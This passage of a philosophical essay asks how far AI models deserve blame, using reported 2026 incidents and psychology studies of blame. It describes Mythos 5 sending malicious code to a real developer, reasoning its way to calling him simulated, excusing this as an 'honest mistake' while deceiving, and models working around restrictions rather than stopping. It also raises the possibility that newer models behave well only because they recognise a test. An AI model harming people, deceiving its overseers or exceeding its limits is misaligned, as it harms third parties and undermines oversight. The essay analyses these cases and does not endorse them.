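The answers about harm and the attacks came from separate runs, so the model may have given the right answer only because the question raised the subject. Tom, too, would have remembered Ruth if somebody had asked him at half past six what he had promised to do that morning. Järviniemi and colleagues found that, depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people. In the rest, the model might have failed to pay attention to the harm, a failure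 Austin would have placed at the stage of appreciating the situation. But Tom would have gone for his car as soon as he remembered, whereas some of the attacking runs did contain reasoning about harm. Inattention is also a poor excuse when the text the model was working from contained up to sixteen statements about who the developer was.

The model may instead have believed that the developer was simulated, as Austin's neighbour believed that the donkey he shot was his own. During the original run, it called the people it was targeting "personas" and repeated such words in the summaries it carried into later stages of the work. When the researchers replaced these words with neutral ones in the replays, the attacks continued.

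A false belief would be a better excuse in four other incidents, which Anthropic assessed in September. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access, whereas at AISI the connection was deliberate. Some attacks continued even after there were clearer signs that the targets were real.

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed fifteen clearly invalid reasons the models gave for thinking the developer was simulated. The most common, in 90% of answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers keep such a file. In 12% of answers, the models cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the developer was simulated, although it really was 2026. All fifteen reasons supported the conclusion that allowed the task to continue. When the researchers questioned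 Mythos 5 after each step of a run, it answered more and more often that the developer was simulated, though it had no good evidence for this.

They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable models from the same company, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Sliwa's poisoner has no excuse if he never read the label on the packet. Mythos 5 did worse, because it had the equivalent of that label in front of it and argued that it was wrong.

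The developer in the replays was simulated, so a model that noticed this could attack without expecting to hurt anyone. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of their comparison because it so often reasoned that its surroundings were fake. Mythos 5 rarely said that the results it was getting were fabricated, and it had already attacked the real developer, so a belief that the developer was simulated probably explains little of its conduct.

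The researchers suggest that the model's safety training may have worked better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks. That would make Mythos 5 rather like Bert with his letters about lawyers. As with Clara's checklist, the test is whether help makes a difference. Telling the model about the harm didn't help, but a prohibition usually did. It seems fairest to say that the model could stop, though nobody has shown that it could do so out of concern for the developer.

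Mythos 5 was not unusual in this respect. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. This gap between answers and behavior depended on the wording of the question. When the question was only whether the developer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

### Who took the blame and who offered excuses

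The model's excuse was that it had made an "honest mistake". It may have been mistaken about the developer, but it tried to add the code again while apologising, so adding the code was not a mistake. Duff observed that people who offer an excuse normally present themselves as answerable, but here the excuse was part of the deception.

AISI partly blamed itself, admitting that its design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in August the institute was also unsure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action". In its first statement, also quoted by Axios, Anthropic blamed nobody and spoke of "the need for a broader conversation" about testing such agents safely.

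By October the language was much harsher. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Arghire (2026) wrote of "severe overreach and dishonesty" under a headline that blamed the model, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*.

People reacted differently to a smaller incident that had happened ten days before AISI noticed its own. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form saying it might have information about a case. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. In the Associated Press's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police said that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families" and called the delay unacceptable. Landymore's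 *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) reports the same complaint about the delay.

Most of this anger was rightly aimed at Anthropic. The model had done roughly what its task required, and Anthropic had chosen to run that task on live websites. The company could have foreseen the harm, just as Friggieri's man with the trench could have foreseen that somebody would fall in. Nobody could sensibly blame Haiku for failing to call the police in August, either.

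Anthropic's review of 9 October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, covers other cases where the model itself seems more at fault. In one, it submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before that step. According to the review, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping in most of the cases. The review describes the overall impact as minimal. Calling the impact minimal addresses the size of the harm but not the complaint about the delay.

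### Words of blame and practical measures

Anthropic and AISI then took measures that fit the objective attitude. AISI stopped giving models internet access by default in its cyber tests, and Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes other measures, including a classifier that sorts a model's actions into safe and unsafe and can block an action, end the task and alert a person. For its September assessment, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged, and found no further incidents as bad as the four it already knew about.

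Newer models also behaved better. In AISI's set of 100 simulated exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised a test. If that is why, they may behave worse when they don't think they're being tested, like Viktor when his calls aren't recorded.

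Nobody demanded an apology from Mythos 5 or discussed whether to forgive it. The researchers asked it many questions, but they counted the answers, as a doctor does when testing a patient's memory. An employer who caught a clerk in the same deception would also have questioned him, but would have expected him to take responsibility for it.

The harsh words don't contradict this treatment. "Dishonest" can describe a kind of conduct without expressing resentment, as when a vet calls a dog vicious. Anthropic had a practical reason to use the word, because an engineer who wants to train a model out of deception has to distinguish deception from error. The parents Strawson describes also scold a child partly to train her.

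The words could still do harm if they drew attention away from the people who could have prevented the incident. "Mythos 5 ignored real-world harm" is true as far as the transcripts show, but a reader could easily miss that the institute had connected the model to the internet and switched off its filters. The jury in Decina didn't face a similar distraction, because it didn't have to consider whether the car was to blame.

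### Surveys of blame for AI errors

Psychologists have tested how people divide blame by giving them short stories about harm caused by an AI system. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies in which 1,153 participants were asked about the system, its designers and its users. Participants blamed the designers and users more when they thought the outcome was more unfair or harmful, but this had little or no effect on how they judged the system. Their reactions to the system depended mainly on whether they thought it was appropriate to blame a machine at all.

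This is close to the difference between an excuse and an exemption. The details of a case matter to someone deciding whether to accept an excuse, but hardly matter to someone who has already decided that machines are exempt.

The same three researchers had found in 2021 that people do blame machines. In two experiments on bail decisions, each with 200 participants, people blamed an AI system about as much as a human who did the same job, and expected both to justify their decisions. However, they assigned the human more responsibility for present duties and future conduct. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that people blame an AI more when they think it has something like a human mind. This may help explain why reporters blamed Mythos 5, which argued and made excuses, while the police blamed Anthropic for Haiku's dull form. Two incidents are too few to be sure, and the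 companies' conduct also differed.

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) asked participants about crashes in which a human and an automated system shared the driving and a pedestrian died. When only one of them had made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have. Most real incidents with language models involve errors by several parties, so this result is probably more relevant to them than studies of a machine acting alone.

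None of these experiments varied how often one system failed, or compared random failures with regular ones. The nearest evidence concerns whether one failure counts against other systems. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports thirteen studies in which 3,724 participants learned of a failure by an AI system or a person in a public service. Participants generalized more readily from an AI's failure to other AI systems than from a person's failure to other people. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) reports a similar result for immoral acts. In its first experiment, with 720 participants, one assistant's bad conduct damaged opinions of its whole group, whether the assistant was a chatbot or a human. In the second, with 684 participants, the agent had its own name, and only an AI's bad conduct damaged opinions of its group.

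The public may treat separate failures by different models as a single record. This is fair when the models are copies of one network, since they share its weaknesses. It is much less fair to hold Mythos 5's record against Claude Opus 5.5, which attacked nobody in AISI's replays.

An experiment on inconsistency itself would be easy to design. Participants could read about a shop assistant, either a person or a model, that gets five refund requests in a hundred wrong. For some participants the errors would be scattered, like Anna's, and for others they would follow a pattern, like Bert's. Other groups would read about twenty or fifty errors. The researchers would ask how angry participants were with the assistant, the developer and the shop, and whether they would thank the assistant for a job well done. Anger at the assistant would fall whether people were excusing or exempting it, but gratitude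 would fall only if they were exempting it.

### What public opinion can settle

Such findings matter more on Strawson's view than on many others. He did not think anyone could justify the practice of blaming as a whole from outside it, so the demands people actually make and the pleas they actually accept are part of the subject. On Hieronymi's account of demands, if customers everywhere stopped resenting models after the tenth wrong answer, that would be some evidence that customers no longer demanded anything of the models.

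But a reaction within the practice can be mistaken, even if most people would share it. You might be furious at a man for treading on your hand, then learn that he was pushed. Tollon denies that a machine can have any regard for others to withhold, and participants who read a paragraph about a chatbot can't refute him. They also don't know facts that bear on a particular case, such as how Mythos 5 behaved when the researchers told it to stop.

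Averages also conceal disagreement. If half the participants think a machine can't be blamed and the other half blame it severely, the mean will show moderate blame, even though no participant holds that view. People have also been wrong about what deserves blame. In 1386 a court at Falaise in Normandy had a sow hanged for killing a child. A survey of the town might well have found strong support for the sentence, but that support would not have shown that the sow deserved it.
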